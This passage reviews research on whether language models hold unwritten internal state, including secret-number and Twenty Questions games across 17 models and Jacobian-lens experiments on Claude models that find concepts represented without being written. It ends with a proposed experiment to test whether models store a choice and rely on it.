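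Even with these controls, success is stronger evidence than failure. A model can consult earlier words at any time, so ordinary training rarely rewards keeping a second copy of them. A model may therefore fail because it never had to learn maintenance.

Success under blocking also leaves open whether the model uses the copy when the original is available. To find out, the researcher can remove the block and replace only the copy with activations from a text in which Bob lives in Italy. If the answer changes to Rome, the model normally uses the copy. If the answer remains Bangkok, the original matters more.

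### Choosing a secret number

A different approach is to ask the model to hold something that was never in the text. Huang and colleagues did this with three games in a study of 17 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

In the first game, the user asks the model to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without saying it. After a standard reply that it has done so, the user asks whether the number is 1, or in other trials 2, 3 and so on. Each question gets 200 separate trials. If the model has chosen one number x and answers honestly, it says yes only when the question names x. The probabilities of a yes must then satisfy

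Σᵢ P(yes | question about i) = Σᵢ P(x = i) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they answered no to almost everything. This is good evidence that they were not honestly reporting a stored choice. A sum near one is much weaker evidence that a model was doing so, since answering yes at random in a tenth of the trials would give the same result.

One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.09 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and almost zero for numbers up to 40, so it can't have been reporting a single choice in all these cases. With numbers up to 10, it answered yes to seven in 60.5% of trials and to six in 20%. The text before the question is the same in every trial, so the model's activations up to that point should also be the same, apart from tiny numerical differences. A stored choice should then be the same number each time. The model seems instead to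 have computed, when the question came, how plausible each number was as a choice.

The second game resembles Twenty Questions. The model must think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. It fails as soon as none of the 60 possible objects fits all its answers. GPT-4o got through all the questions without a contradiction in 13.5% of trials, and GPT-4o-mini never did.

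Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a stable internal choice, but their control experiment weakens this explanation. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step, it finished only 21% of trials without a contradiction. Adding the correct rankings of the objects raised this to 27.5%. Most failures therefore remained even when the model was given the object, so the game also measures how consistently the model makes comparisons.

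In the third game, the model thinks of four numbers and then follows instructions to repeat, move and remove them. A mathematical rule guarantees that the last remaining number matches one the model set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the three versions of GPT-4o produced this match in at most 4 of 150 trials, while Llama-3.1-405B did so in 39. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, succeeded every time. The difference can't be attributed to maintenance alone, because a model that answers immediately must also choose the numbers and make a long series of changes to them.

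### Concepts that a model does not write

Gurnee and colleagues looked inside the model instead of inferring its state from its answers. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a method called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. For the residual stream h at a given layer and position t, it uses

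J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

The derivative measures how a small change at position t affects the final layer at the same or a later position t′. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts. W converts the result into a score for each word or word piece, and "norm" adjusts the size of the vector. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can describe. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation.

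In one experiment, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared.

The model can thus represent one thing while it writes about another. But the instruction remains in the context, so the model could look it up again at each token. The order of "nine" and "seven" is what we would expect if the model repeated the calculation at that token, although it could also have read each result from the same layer at an earlier token.

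The concepts also affect the model's answers. To complete a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swapping produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another 90 questions, swapping the part of a concept inside the J-space worked in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder worked in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space part constant.

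Another experiment comes closer to showing a model storing information without writing it down. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations during the user's message. The model later reported the word in 54% of trials. When they disabled the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best copy J-space content between positions, the rate fell to 9%. Disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate.

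The word was never in the text, so the model must have used the altered activations rather than looking up a written word. It could still have retrieved the information from the cache. The researchers note that, because of attention, the J-space doesn't have to maintain information from one token to the next.

Dehaene and Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), point out that transformers lack the recurrent activity that sustains information in the brain. They suggested testing whether a model needs the J-space to connect events across a delay. In the resulting experiment, the word "violin" at the start of a sequence always meant that "river" would come last. Preliminary results indicate that removing J-space content impaired the prediction over longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. The model could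 still attend to "violin", so blocking that attention would better test whether the J-space maintains information.

### Capacity and reuse in the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also had the model read lists of 80 words. With unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any one point across all the relevant layers, and one or two in a single layer. Earlier words dropped out as new ones arrived. With words from one category, the lens showed almost the whole list after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read. It must therefore have been showing the shared category rather than a memory of each word.

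Six is close to the human limit of three to five chunks, but the two numbers measure different things. Cowan's figure measures how much people can recall or use. The list experiment did not test whether the model could still recall a word that had dropped out, though the word's keys and values were still in the cache. The lens also recognises only concepts whose name is a single token, so it may miss others.

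The evidence for reuse is more direct. The researchers made the same change to the model's representation, replacing "France" with "China", whether the question was about the capital, the language or the continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across 16 relations involving countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Many later computations can therefore use the same representation, though far from always.

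In a separate commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that the model has a set of privileged representations, but doubt that the experiments prove these form a unified system, because the representations could become accessible and affect later processing through various independent mechanisms. This objection also applies to the reuse test, which requires a shared mechanism and not just a shared format for concepts.

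### Whether the two studies conflict

Huang and colleagues found that models mostly fail to make a secret choice and stick to it. Gurnee and colleagues found that other, more recent models can represent unwritten concepts and use them. These findings are compatible because the researchers supplied the concept in the implanted-word experiment, while the model has to choose one itself in the number game. When Claude had to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, but the model could have chosen it only at that moment.

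The studies conflict over the explanation for the failures. Huang and colleagues regard them as a fundamental limit of the architecture. The strongest form of this claim is hard to reconcile with the implanted-word experiment, in which a transformer carried unwritten information from one position to another. The models in the number game may never have learned to store a choice, or may have stored one without using it.

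A combined experiment could distinguish these possibilities. The following design is a proposal, and it uses countries because exchanges worked better for them than for numbers:

1. Ask the model to think of a country without naming it, and use the lens to look for one during the standard reply.
2. In separate runs, ask whether the country is France, China and so on.
3. Repeat the runs after exchanging the country that the lens showed for another, only at the tokens of the reply.
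4. As a control, exchange two countries that the lens did not show.

If the model has stored a choice and uses it, the exchange should make it say yes to the new country instead of the original one, while the control should change nothing. If the lens shows a country but the exchange has no effect, the model has represented a possible choice without relying on it. If no country appears until the question comes, the model has probably not made a choice, although the lens could have missed one.
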